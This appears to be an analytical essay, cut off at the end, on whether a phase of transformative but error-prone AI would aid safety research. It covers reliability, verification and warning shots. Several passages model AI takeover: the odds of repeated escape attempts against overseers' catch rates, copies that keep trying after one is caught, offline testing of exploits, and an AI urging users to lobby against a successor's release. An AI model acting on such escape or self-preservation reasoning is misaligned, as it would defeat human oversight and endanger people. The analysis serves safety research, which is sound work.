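# Whether an unreliable early phase of transformative AI would help or hurt safety research

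## The question and the ideas it rests on

Many researchers expect artificial intelligence to change the economy and science as deeply as the industrial revolution did, and some of them also fear that AI this powerful could escape human control. The change could come without the loss of control. An AI system might do a month of a skilled researcher's work in a day, but spoil one project in five in ways nobody notices at first. A laboratory could still benefit greatly from it, since most of the projects would be sound. But errors accumulate when projects build on each other. If the faults are independent, a result that depends on five such projects has only about a one in three chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of resting entirely on sound work. A plan to seize power would presumably also need many steps to go right.

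The world might go through an unreliable phase, some years in which AI systems are useful enough to transform it but too error-prone, slow or expensive to take control of it. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether such a phase is possible and whether it would help their research.

### Transformative, capable, reliable, aligned

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) uses *transformative AI* for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Karnofsky was writing for, later published a note to correct the impression that the term meant something smaller, like the "4th industrial revolution". The note charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the first industrial revolution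 is much larger than the change from the Black Death or the two world wars.

The definition says nothing about all-round ability, however. Karnofsky deliberately left room for AI that lacks many human abilities and has its effect through a few fields where it outdoes people. An unreliable phase is conceivable only because of that room. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed version, which any of three things would satisfy:

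- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition
- AI that could do the work behind most full-time jobs, or over half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology that drives the transition itself

The month-in-a-day system might fail the tests that include the word "unaided", because people have to find its spoiled projects, but it might still meet the broad definition through its effects. Karnofsky accepted that neither version strictly implies the other.

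Other writers define transformative AI differently, and some of their definitions settle the question in advance. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines it as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, which leaves little room for a system that ruins a fifth of its research. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a forecast for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and would also be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned. Under that definition, AI that is too weak to take over cannot be transformative. Earlier in the same piece, Ord joins much the same conditions with "or" instead of "and", which makes a harmless transformative phase possible. People who disagree about whether transformative AI can come before dangerous AI may therefore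 be using different definitions. Karnofsky's broad definition leaves the matter open to evidence.

We probably won't be able to date the start of the phase exactly. Ord compares human-level AI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from below, but hikers who climb into it can't say which step took them inside. Ord thinks it is already debatable whether current systems are at human level.

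*Capability* is what a system can do at its best or on average, and *reliability* is how consistently it does so across repeated runs, changed conditions and rare cases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction but ties reliability to the conditions developers designed the system for. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and car engineering to split reliability into four parts: consistency from run to run, robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether the system's stated confidence tracks its success) and safety (a limit on how bad failures get).

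One of their formulas shows how much reliability can differ between systems with the same overall success rate. It scores each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and averages the scores over all the tasks. Suppose two systems each succeed on 80% of their runs. If one always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth, it scores 1. If the other succeeds on 80% of its runs at every task, it scores 0.36.

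In the laboratory example, if the spoiled projects are always the ones that involve, say, messy field data, people can learn to keep the system away from field data. But someone has to check every project if the failures are random. If each check takes a week, a month's work that the system does in a day takes a little over a week in total. More capable systems do not automatically avoid this problem. Rabanser and colleagues treat all four parts of reliability as independent of raw capability, and in their tests reliability improved only slightly as accuracy rose.

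*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system can fail by doing the intended task badly or by doing an unintended task well, and only the second kind of failure raises the classic worry about control. The literature often blurs the two. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), much current research defines alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. Read literally, that definition counts every botched task as an alignment failure, even when the system was pursuing the intended goal.

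Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that researchers use "alignment" for different aims, which can conflict. Some mean reliable performance of tasks. Others mean avoiding takeover, where the danger comes from competent systems pursuing the wrong goals. Someone worried about misinformation wants models to make fewer things up, while someone worried about takeover may object that this makes the models more competent without making them safer. An unreliable phase would sharpen the conflict, because some of the errors that ruin research may also keep the system from taking control, and a company that removes those errors is also ending the phase.

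Most fears about control concern *superintelligence*, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Bengio and colleagues call the feared outcome loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In this debate, "dangerous" means able to cause loss of control. Unreliable systems can do plenty of harm without being dangerous in this sense. How much of the danger arrives before superintelligence is unsettled, and *Which questions can't we punt?*, a research agenda for AI strategy, lists this among the questions people need to answer early.

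### Errors, slowness and cost

An AI system might be unable to take control because it makes too many mistakes, because it is too slow, or because it costs too much to run. These limits could disappear at quite different speeds, which the label "not good enough yet" obscures.

Rare errors may well take the longest to fix, since someone has to come across a fault before anyone can fix it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits the pace of progress, because developers have to wait for systems to fail in real conditions and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. The wait grows as failures become rarer. If a system fails one time in five, 14 trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but if it fails one time in a thousand, the same chance takes about 3,000 trials. Both figures assume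 that whoever checks the output recognises a failure on sight. Where a test suite or a proof checker can check the output, a developer can run thousands of trials overnight. Nothing similar exists for a research agenda or a long-range forecast, so errors there might outlast errors in code by years. A system that learned to catch its own mistakes could shorten the process, which is one reason all of this is uncertain.

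Slowness is more of an engineering matter, since faster chips and running many copies in parallel both help. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* starts from the premise that AI works much faster than people do, and that starting up millions of copies costs far less than training millions of employees. If so, thinking time is unlikely to hold research back, and waiting for experiments is more likely to. Cells in a dish grow no faster for an AI than for a person, and extra copies do not shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the last.

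An AI that is too expensive for an ordinary office already has its full abilities, and a government or a rich company could decide to pay for it at any time. A phase that depended on cost alone would therefore offer little protection against the best-funded users. Cost also matters more for some tests of transformative AI than for others. Karnofsky's employment test requires rough cost parity with human workers, but the science test has no cost requirement, so an AI scientist at ten times a human salary could still qualify.

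Even if a technology improves gradually, its use can spread suddenly. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* notes in a footnote that this can happen once the technology crosses some threshold of reliability or cost. The threshold depends on the use. A tool that drafts hypotheses can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time, but one that runs a power grid cannot.

### Two questions and two comparisons

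If AI can be transformative before it is dangerous, the time in between might or might not improve safety research. Researchers might spend it studying systems that differ from the dangerous ones in whatever turns out to matter most. Or they might be overwhelmed by slop, meaning AI output that looks right to the person checking it but is wrong or empty. *Which questions can’t we punt?* raises the worry about slop when it asks how to make early systems help research as much as possible.

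Whether the phase helps also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that without an unreliable phase, AI would become transformative and dangerous in the same year, say 2035. There are two ways to add a five-year phase to this timeline.

If the first transformative AI still arrives in 2035, dangerous AI is delayed until 2040, and safety researchers get five extra years, with better tools and more advanced systems to study. If instead dangerous AI still arrives in 2035, transformative AI must come in 2030, and researchers get no extra time. They would, however, have powerful but flawed assistants during the five years before dangerous AI arrives, and the public would have seen what AI can do. But the economy may be in upheaval during those years, and people may have grown used to trusting systems that make mistakes.

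If transformative AI arrives on the same date with or without the unreliable phase, the phase looks good almost by definition, because it delays the danger and most safety researchers would welcome a delay in any form. If the danger arrives on the same date either way, the phase is better only if five years of flawed help from AI would do more for safety research than five years of ordinary work in a calmer world. Some of the disagreement about the phase probably comes from people holding different dates fixed without saying so.

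In practice, an early start to the phase could also bring dangerous AI forward, because useful systems bring in revenue and speed up AI research. Both dates are also uncertain. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI, in the demanding sense that includes the power to take over, runs from 3 to 100 years. The kind of evidence that leads someone to expect a phase therefore matters. Evidence that errors are hard to eliminate pushes back the expected date of dangerous AI, which means more time before it arrives. Evidence that flawed systems are already changing the economy brings forward the expected date of transformative AI, but doesn't by itself imply any extra time.

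### The takeoff debate and the first transformative systems

An older debate concerns *takeoff speed*, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord counted days to months as fast and years or decades as slow. They preferred slow, partly because researchers would see more clearly the problems they faced. Many people now say "slow" when they mean smooth, which is confusing because a smooth takeoff may well come sooner, as *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* adds a distinction between how fast AI's abilities grow and how fast its impact on the world does. An unreliable phase is a somewhat separate matter. It can begin before AI is human-level in all areas, and even a long one could end in a fast takeoff if the errors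 that held the systems back went away within a few months.

Owen Cotton-Barratt returned to the subject in Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), written with Oliver Sourbut and a co-author who posts as Lizka. They argue that the first transformative systems deserve study in their own right. AI might first transform the economy, science, the way people find information and make decisions, or who holds power. Whichever change comes first affects who has influence, what people think of AI and what tools they have when the next one arrives, so the right preparation depends on the order.

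Forethought describes three paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in a world much like the present one. That path has little or no unreliable phase. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents take on larger and larger tasks, research speeds up but still needs people, and society learns by trial and error to handle the agents before any intelligence explosion takes off. This path is the closest to an unreliable phase, although Forethought sorts the paths by what AI changes and says little about how often the systems fail. In the "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people learn things and coordinate. Errors could be especially damaging there, because people would be relying on the faulty systems to notice that something was wrong.

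Forethought argues that working only on superintelligence, even if it matters most in the end, amounts to a bet on the silent path. Technology rarely advances in the large jumps that path requires, so systems well short of superintelligence should already be able to change a great deal. People today can also predict early changes better than late ones, and nobody later will be able to go back and improve them. Lizka warns that if the bet is wrong, most preparation for advanced AI could be nearly worthless. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised technical researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs because so little other safety work would get done in those worlds. The later article accepts that those worlds are neglected but doubts that people are often well placed to help on the silent path.

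The argument is a better reason to study the early period than to welcome it. Forethought thinks much faster economic growth could leave society richer, practised at handling AI and more willing to pay for safety, or could leave it with mass unemployment, opaque rule by small elites and wars over new technology. It also thinks people can partly choose the order of events, and that funders and developers could try to bring the more helpful changes forward. That would make a policy of the comparison in which the date of danger is fixed. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, OpenAI's strategy rests on a related assumption, that the safest course is for powerful AI to come early and then improve gradually.

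## Whether AI can be transformative yet too error-prone or slow to be dangerous

Accumulating errors, the problem in the laboratory, are also the main reason to expect an unreliable phase. If a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any one of them spoils the result, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task correctly only 37% of the time (0.99 to the hundredth power). An AI that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will succeed 90% of the time, although the two systems would look almost the same in a short demonstration.

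Taking control from people would presumably be a very long task. An AI might have to escape its developer's computers, find money and hardware, hide for months and then beat governments that were trying to stop it. If that takes a thousand steps, an AI that is 99% reliable per step succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Most useful work is much shorter, and someone can redo it if it goes wrong. A company whose AI botches a market analysis loses an afternoon, but people would probably shut down an AI after a failed takeover. So it seems that AI systems could do a lot of useful work and still nearly always fail if they tried to seize power.

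### How fast failure grows with length

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared this reasoning with data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR reports an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ord found that METR's data fit a simple model in which the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

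The model implies that high reliability is a long way off. The time horizon at 99% success is about a seventieth of the horizon at 50%, and each further "nine" of reliability divides it by ten. An agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. Time horizons were then doubling every seven months, a pace at which each extra nine takes about two years. If they doubled every four months, it would take a little over one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports a somewhat steeper drop than the model predicts, with horizons at 80% success four to six times shorter than at 50%.

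Ord later gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a curve in which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *s* sets the scale and *k* = 1 gives the constant rate. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A value below 1 means that the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on.

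For the agent with the 40-hour horizon, replacing the constant rate with *k* = 0.6 cuts the 99% horizon from 35 minutes to about two, but raises the chance of completing a 400-hour task from 0.1% to 6%. Ordinary work that needs high reliability is therefore further away than the constant rate suggested, and very long plans are more likely to succeed. Ord adds that METR's usual curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer, so these figures are very uncertain. A takeover would be an even longer task, and nobody has data on tasks of that length.

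Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the curves cannot show whether failure becomes less likely during a task. Suppose half of all hour-long tasks are easy for some agent and half are nearly impossible. The agent fails the nearly impossible ones early, so failures become rarer later, even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Repeated runs suggest that tasks do differ like this. In METR's data, an agent's runs at the same task all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. In four experiments, Zhao also gave two open models a task and a version of it with twice as many steps. The models did worse on the shared opening steps in the longer version each time, so a step that a model can do on its own may be harder as part of a longer task.

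The second finding is reassuring if we rely on errors for protection, because it means long plans are even harder. The first is more worrying, because if an agent mostly either can or can't do a given task, it would fail at a takeover more because it lacked a skill than because of bad luck, and the next model might have that skill.

### "Reliability is part of skill"

Some people think the idea of a capable but unreliable AI is confused. Nobody would call an accountant highly skilled if he did superb work for 99 clients and lost the hundredth client's savings. Employers would give an AI like that little responsibility, so it wouldn't transform much. By the time companies trusted AI enough for it to change the economy, it would also be reliable enough to be dangerous.

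In an exchange with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, said it was misleading to describe AI as having excellent abilities and merely lacking reliability. Cotra thinks AI was already superhuman at some tasks, such as coding, but still worse than humans at noticing and correcting its own errors. On this view, error correction is an ability like any other and could improve quickly, without years of incremental gains in reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%.

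The objection is strong for jobs in which a single mistake is a disaster, but many jobs aren't like that. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in the same exchange that AI tools for writing research reports had proved more useful than AI agents for shopping. A flawed report does little damage until someone acts on it, whereas a shopping agent spends real money. Employers also give plenty of work to unreliable people, as long as somebody checks it.

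### What checking can and cannot buy

Checking can make an unreliable AI much more reliable when the AI can try a problem many times. Suppose an AI solves a certain kind of problem on only 9% of its attempts. It makes 25 independent attempts at each problem, and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer. All 25 attempts fail only 9.5% of the time (0.91^25), so the AI and checker together succeed about 90% of the time.

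Software that checks mathematical proofs is close to perfect, and many of OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026 came with proofs in a form it can check. An AI that was wrong nine times out of ten could therefore transform mathematics, because its users could rely on the proofs that passed the check. This is probably the best answer to the claim that unreliable AI can't be transformative, but it depends on two assumptions that often fail.

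One assumption is that the attempts are independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a small language model with an average success rate of 27% per attempt on the problems in a mathematics test. If all the problems were equally hard for the model, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems however often it tried. Adding a second model had limited benefit because it tended to fail on the same problems. In the worst case, the AI with the 9% success rate always solves the same 9% of problems and never solves the rest, so the other 24 attempts add nothing.

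The other assumption is that the checker never passes a wrong answer. Suppose instead that it accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability *f*, and let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct. If the user picks at random from the answers that pass, the chance of getting a correct one is at most *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)), however many attempts the AI makes. With *p* at 9% and *f* at 10%, the limit is 50%. The 25 attempts that gave a 90% success rate with a perfect checker give 49% with this one.

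Harder problems make this worse, because correct answers become rarer while the checker still accepts some wrong ones. If only 1% of attempts are correct and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, at most about half of the accepted answers will be correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, where the share of accepted answers that were wrong grew with the number of attempts a problem needed.

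Software tests are only moderately reliable checkers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated attempts, notes that test suites can pass faulty programs and reject good ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs, kept those that passed basic tests, and then tested them much more thoroughly. Weaker models got more faulty programs past the basic tests, so some could not match a single attempt by a strong model even with unlimited retries. When Stroebl and colleagues also applied a penalty for each hidden bug, the best number of attempts was often below ten. If the penalty exceeded the value of a working program, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

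Using other AI systems as checkers doesn't solve the problem, because their mistakes overlap. In one set of mathematics answers that Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong ones fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

An unreliable phase would therefore change some fields far more than others. Work that can be checked easily and reliably could speed up enormously, while work that is hard to check might barely change or might fill up with low-quality AI output.

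Checking would also help an AI with parts of a takeover. A method of breaking into a computer either works or doesn't, and an AI could test it thousands of times on its own copy of the software without alarming anyone. It could not test a real government's response this way, so the technical steps of a takeover might become reliable well before the political and physical ones.

### Whether errors keep AI safe

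In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses how developers might use AI to stop every rival project from building a dangerous system. His deliberately extreme example is burning all the world's advanced computer chips. Yudkowsky argues that developers could not train an AI to do this by trial and error, because people would notice long before the thousandth failed try. An error-prone AI trying to seize power faces the same obstacle, and how much this protects people depends on how often they notice its failed attempts.

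Suppose an AI repeatedly attempts something dangerous. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance that people catch it and stop all further attempts. Otherwise, the attempt fails unnoticed and the AI tries again. The AI succeeds before people catch it in 1/(1 + 20) of cases, or about 5%. If people catch only 1% of attempts, it succeeds first in half of cases, even though each attempt still has a 99% chance of failing.

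In the long run, the outcome depends only on the ratio of the AI's chance of succeeding on each attempt to its overseers' chance of catching it. If the AI becomes ten times less competent and its overseers ten times less watchful, the final odds stay the same, but the contest takes longer. People could use that time to improve their defences. If both chances are 1%, the AI has only a 9% chance of succeeding within its first ten attempts.

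A success rate of 1% may be far too high. If the AI succeeds only once in 23,000 attempts, as with the thousand-step plan, and defenders catch 1% of attempts, its chance of succeeding before it is caught is about 0.4%. Correlated failures also help the defenders, because if a plan fails for lack of some skill, the AI gains nothing by trying it again.

But the calculation also makes the demanding assumption that catching one attempt prevents all later ones. If people shut down only the copy they caught, the others could keep trying until they succeeded or were caught too. With 100 copies, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time even if people caught 20% of attempts, provided that the copies' chances were independent. To prevent this, developers would have to withdraw every copy after the first caught attempt, perhaps doing great damage to their business. Narayanan, who expects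 errors to persist, still advises people to assume that every model will be able to escape and copy itself.

An AI might act even when its odds of success are poor, rather than wait for better ones. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, an online essay about dangers that arrive before superintelligence, argues that until an AI can make sure that its successors share its goals, it has as much to fear from a more powerful AI as people do. It might therefore make a desperate attempt to stop the next model, for instance by urging all its users to lobby politicians against the release. A commenter on the essay doubts this, and thinks an AI assistant might happily help to build its successor without worrying about whose goals the successor will have.

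The essay also describes a kind of inconsistency that would make AI safer. "Weak willed geniuses" would be very able systems that take their aims from whoever is using them. Copies of such a system would have different aims, and people could use some of them to guard against others. The author sees no particular reason for this to change quickly, because developers don't train directly for consistent aims across copies. But shared memory, longer tasks and letting copies delegate to each other would all make their aims more consistent, and companies have commercial reasons to add all three.

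A takeover might also need fewer steps than it seems to. Yudkowsky's list of dangerous systems includes an AI that gets onto the internet without permission and builds something smarter than itself on computers it has hacked. The original AI would have to be reliable only until its successor could take over the rest of the plan. A takeover may not even need a plan. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, by Joe Carlsmith, includes cases in which many AI systems each seek power in harmful ways, without coordinating, and people lose control through the combined effect. Multiplying the success rates of a thousand steps can't measure the risk in such cases, because they don't depend on a single series of steps all succeeding.

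### Harm that needs no reliability

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control depends on AI with broad, human-like ability, but argues that many other serious risks don't. An expert who wants to make a biological weapon needs a model that is very good at biology, not one that can also book a flight. If AI progress stays as uneven as it has been, Transformer expects the first society-wide risks to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest.

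Errors protect much less against misuse than against a takeover by AI, because the person misusing the system can check its answers, discard the bad ones and supply whatever skills it lacks. A criminal who sends a million fraudulent messages can ignore the ones that fail. Another commenter on *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* thinks even nuclear war might need only one success, since deepfakes might persuade a missile crew to launch. This seems to underestimate launch procedures, which exist partly to resist false orders, but a forger who can try many targets needs only one of them to respond.

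In accidents, the errors themselves cause the damage. If AI systems make ten million decisions a day across an economy, and one in a million goes seriously wrong, ten serious failures happen every day. Some harms don't look like failures at the time. Transformer suggests that extreme flattery by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, may have played a part in several suicides.

None of this rules out an unreliable phase, but the phase could include an engineered pandemic.

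### Slow or expensive AI

Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine that a small team had built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, but was too slow and expensive to sell because it checked everything three times. Narayanan said this would be very convincing evidence against the view that reliability takes years of real-world experience, since cost barriers don't last long. But Narayanan had seen nothing to suggest that anyone could get that reliability by using more computing power without new ideas.

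That was in April 2025, and the arithmetic of checking suggests that Narayanan's doubt should apply where there is no good checker. More computing power allows more attempts and more rounds of checking, but it doesn't by itself make the checker better. Where a good checker exists, money can buy reliability, and the price falls as chips improve. Nothing like a proof checker exists for wedding plans, and an agent that has misunderstood what the couple want will probably misunderstand it all three times. If Cotra is right that AI mainly lacks the ability to notice its own errors, a single advance could supply the missing checker for many kinds of work at once.

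AI that was reliable but expensive would create a different kind of early period. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers improve AI mainly by having it do far more computation on each task. The first human-level systems might then cost more than human workers. Safety researchers could study these systems, and governments could see demonstrations, before they had much effect on society. Developers also couldn't run as many copies at first. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many. This would be a useful warning period, but it would come before the unreliable phase.

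There is some evidence for such an interval, but it is thin. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a METR chart to estimate what several AI agents cost per hour of human work they replaced. At their cheapest, they cost between 40 cents and $40, against about $120 for a human software engineer. On the longest tasks it could manage, OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour and still failed half the time. Ord inferred that the hourly cost was probably rising, which would widen the gap between what AI could do and what was worth paying for. However, Ord noted that the prices for OpenAI's models were rough estimates, and a later analysis of METR's data found costs far below human wages with no upward trend.

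An AI's slowness protects people mainly when speed decides the outcome, such as when the AI is breaking into a network while its defenders are responding. Slowness matters much less during preparation, because an AI that needs a month to plan what a person could plan in a week loses little if nobody is watching.

### When the phase would be long, short or absent

The unreliable phase would last longest if the remaining errors were rare and varied, and appeared mainly in work that is hard to check. Developers would then be slow to remove them, while AI transformed mathematics, software and other fields where work can be checked reliably. Careful monitoring would help keep such systems from taking control, especially if developers withdrew every copy of a model after catching one serious attempt.

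This phase could end within months if most errors had a common cause, such as the poor self-correction that Cotra describes, or if cost was the only thing holding AI back. Error-prone systems could also end it by improving AI, since AI research involves a lot of code and measurable results. If Anyone Builds It's *What if AI is developed only slowly*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that fairly dumb AIs, given a very long time to think, might turn out to be decent AI researchers and set off rapid progress within six months. It says the field might also stall for six years waiting for an insight that then takes another six years to mature.

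There might be no such phase if employers refused to give AI important work until it made almost no errors, because the first widely trusted systems could then be dangerous from the start. The phase could also be skipped if AI companies kept their best systems for their own research until those systems were far more capable. And if humans can lose control through many small grabs for power by AI systems, as in some of Carlsmith's cases, they could start losing it while each system was still making many mistakes.

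## Arguments that an unreliable period would give safety researchers time

Nobody knows what form powerful AI will take, so safety researchers have to guess which problems it will pose. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued for slow takeoffs in 2014, partly because early safety work depends on these guesses and may not help. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have some years to fit their projects to the actual threat. Cotton-Barratt and Ord guess that this could make the work "several times more valuable".

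Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, suggested an even bigger difference. Specific research done far in advance might be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later. The early research could address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach, other people might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it easy.

These numbers are judgements, and they concern a slightly different period. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's slow takeoff begins when AI is roughly at human level, whereas an unreliable phase could begin earlier, with systems that are less like the dangerous ones. For example, experiments on whether an error-prone system hides its aims from its overseers will help only if a more competent system would hide its aims in a similar way.

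The argument also assumes that experiments will reveal the important problems. Some researchers think no amount of experimenting will reveal the worst ones, and that finding them will take mathematical tools for understanding what goes on inside a system. They expect little from extra years with weak AI. For everyone else, the value of the period depends on how many of the problems experiments can reveal, and nobody has a good way to estimate that in advance.

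### Problems that companies have to fix

An AI company can't easily sell a product that ignores its instructions. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that this commercial incentive changes who does the safety research. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems first appear in systems that are useful but not dangerous, and companies put a lot of ordinary engineering effort into fixing them. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is today, so people who already worry about it do most of the alignment work.

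Shlegeris thinks companies will adopt simple versions of several well-known safety proposals without being urged to. One is to use existing AI systems to help people judge a new system's answers, which would be an obvious thing to try for a company that already relies on AI to answer its questions. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Safety researchers should therefore try to predict which parts of the problem companies will neglect, and work on those.

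This would free up researchers' time if the faults that lose customers overlap with those that could lead to a loss of control. The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, suggests some overlap. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, partly by arguing that companies would have adopted RLHF or some cruder substitute anyway. A critic in the comments pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, known as Sydney, which had apparently been through only simpler training. The critic called it "economically unviable" because it behaved so badly.

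The critic's account of Sydney's training was partly guesswork, but if it was right, companies had a strong commercial reason to use at least one alignment method. In that case, people who developed the method for safety also helped make chatbots profitable. Christiano and the critic disagreed about how much that mattered. Christiano guessed that dangerous AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, and worried even more about the new competitors that ChatGPT drew in.

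Buyers reward the kinds of safety they notice. They notice when a chatbot insults them, but they might never notice that a chatbot behaves well only because it expects someone to check. An unreliable phase would therefore bring far more work on the alignment problems buyers notice and perhaps hardly any on the others.

### Failures that persuade people

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought wider public concern might matter more than better-aimed research. If people could see that the danger was close, safety work might get as much support as work on climate change, or more, and the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds. They did not say an accident would be necessary for this. Others hope for a *warning shot*, a visible AI failure that falls short of catastrophe but makes people take a danger more seriously. Error-prone systems in wide use should produce many failures.

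Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed this in 2022 in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. COVID-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and Soares had urged colleagues to treat it as a practice run by getting governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He wrote that the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing", even though he considered this a far easier target than AI because the research was often publicly funded and had no big industry behind it.

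Several people who replied were more hopeful. One listed strong government responses to the 11 September attacks, the Y2K computer bug, loose Soviet nuclear weapons and the threat of asteroids, some of which came before any disaster. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these. Someone who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain had found that policy fairly easy to influence. Another reply suggested that a warning shot might lead the top AI companies to slow down even if governments did nothing, which might give safety researchers a couple of years.

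The examples show that one pandemic is weak evidence about governments in general. The Y2K bug is probably the closest match to the faults of an unreliable phase, since it was a dull technical fault in systems that everyone used. But it had a known deadline and a known fix, and companies stood to lose money if they ignored it, whereas a company that sells flawed AI might lose money by stopping sales.

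The kind of failure matters too. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* focuses on incidents that reveal both impressive technical ability and clear misalignment, such as a model defeating security measures in a way that only makes sense as an escape attempt. Incidents with a more innocent explanation would be much less persuasive. This is a problem for the argument, because an unreliable system fails mostly through incompetence. When an AI agent deletes a customer's database by mistake, people learn to keep backups and may even conclude that AI is too stupid to be a threat.

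People also need to have thought about the danger beforehand. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* says that several warning shots have already failed because even experts couldn't agree on what was happening. Its author reacted strongly to ChatGPT, but only after years of working out what such a system would mean. So an unreliable period would persuade more people if someone had explained beforehand what a failure would be evidence of. Even then, some might conclude mainly that AI is powerful and deserves more investment.

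### AI as a research assistant

Even an AI system that often failed could help with the research during this period by running experiments, searching for flaws in other models and writing software that safety researchers need. Some researchers already plan for this. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* advises leaving such work until AI can do it, although it adds that past projects of this kind were a good way to build expertise.

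A common objection is that AI's help with alignment will come too late. Alignment research resembles other AI research, so a system that can do the hard parts of alignment can probably do the hard parts of both, and may set off rapid self-improvement at about the same time. However, AI that does half of the work in both fields would help with alignment before then, though it would also bring rapid self-improvement closer. A leading company could also choose to use its systems mainly for safety, and some alignment research needs less computing power than building better models does.

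The share of automated research that goes to safety would depend on who owns the systems. A commenter on an essay about late-stage safety work imagined that three companies had the most powerful models and that one of them cared mainly about safety, so about a third of all automated research might go to safety. Two years later, eight companies might have such models, and the share might be an eighth. The commenter concluded that it might be better for automated research to start early than late, if the systems could do useful alignment work by then. Only experiments can show whether that condition holds.

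AI help also affects the value of what people do beforehand. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts an additive view of this effect with a multiplicative one. In the additive view, if people contribute 100 units of research and AI contributes 1,000, doubling the human part raises the total by only 9%. In the multiplicative view, people act more like supervisors, whose understanding determines how much of the AI's output they can direct and judge, so doubling their understanding might double the useful output. Researchers therefore lose little by waiting for the unreliable phase if the additive view is right, but otherwise they should learn as much as they can before it starts.

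A reply to the post argues that supervision won't be the bottleneck for long, and that researchers should work on ways to use more powerful models safely, such as better monitoring. Whether or not supervision remains the bottleneck, the unreliable period helps safety research most if people have prepared for it.

### Work that has to wait, and work that can't

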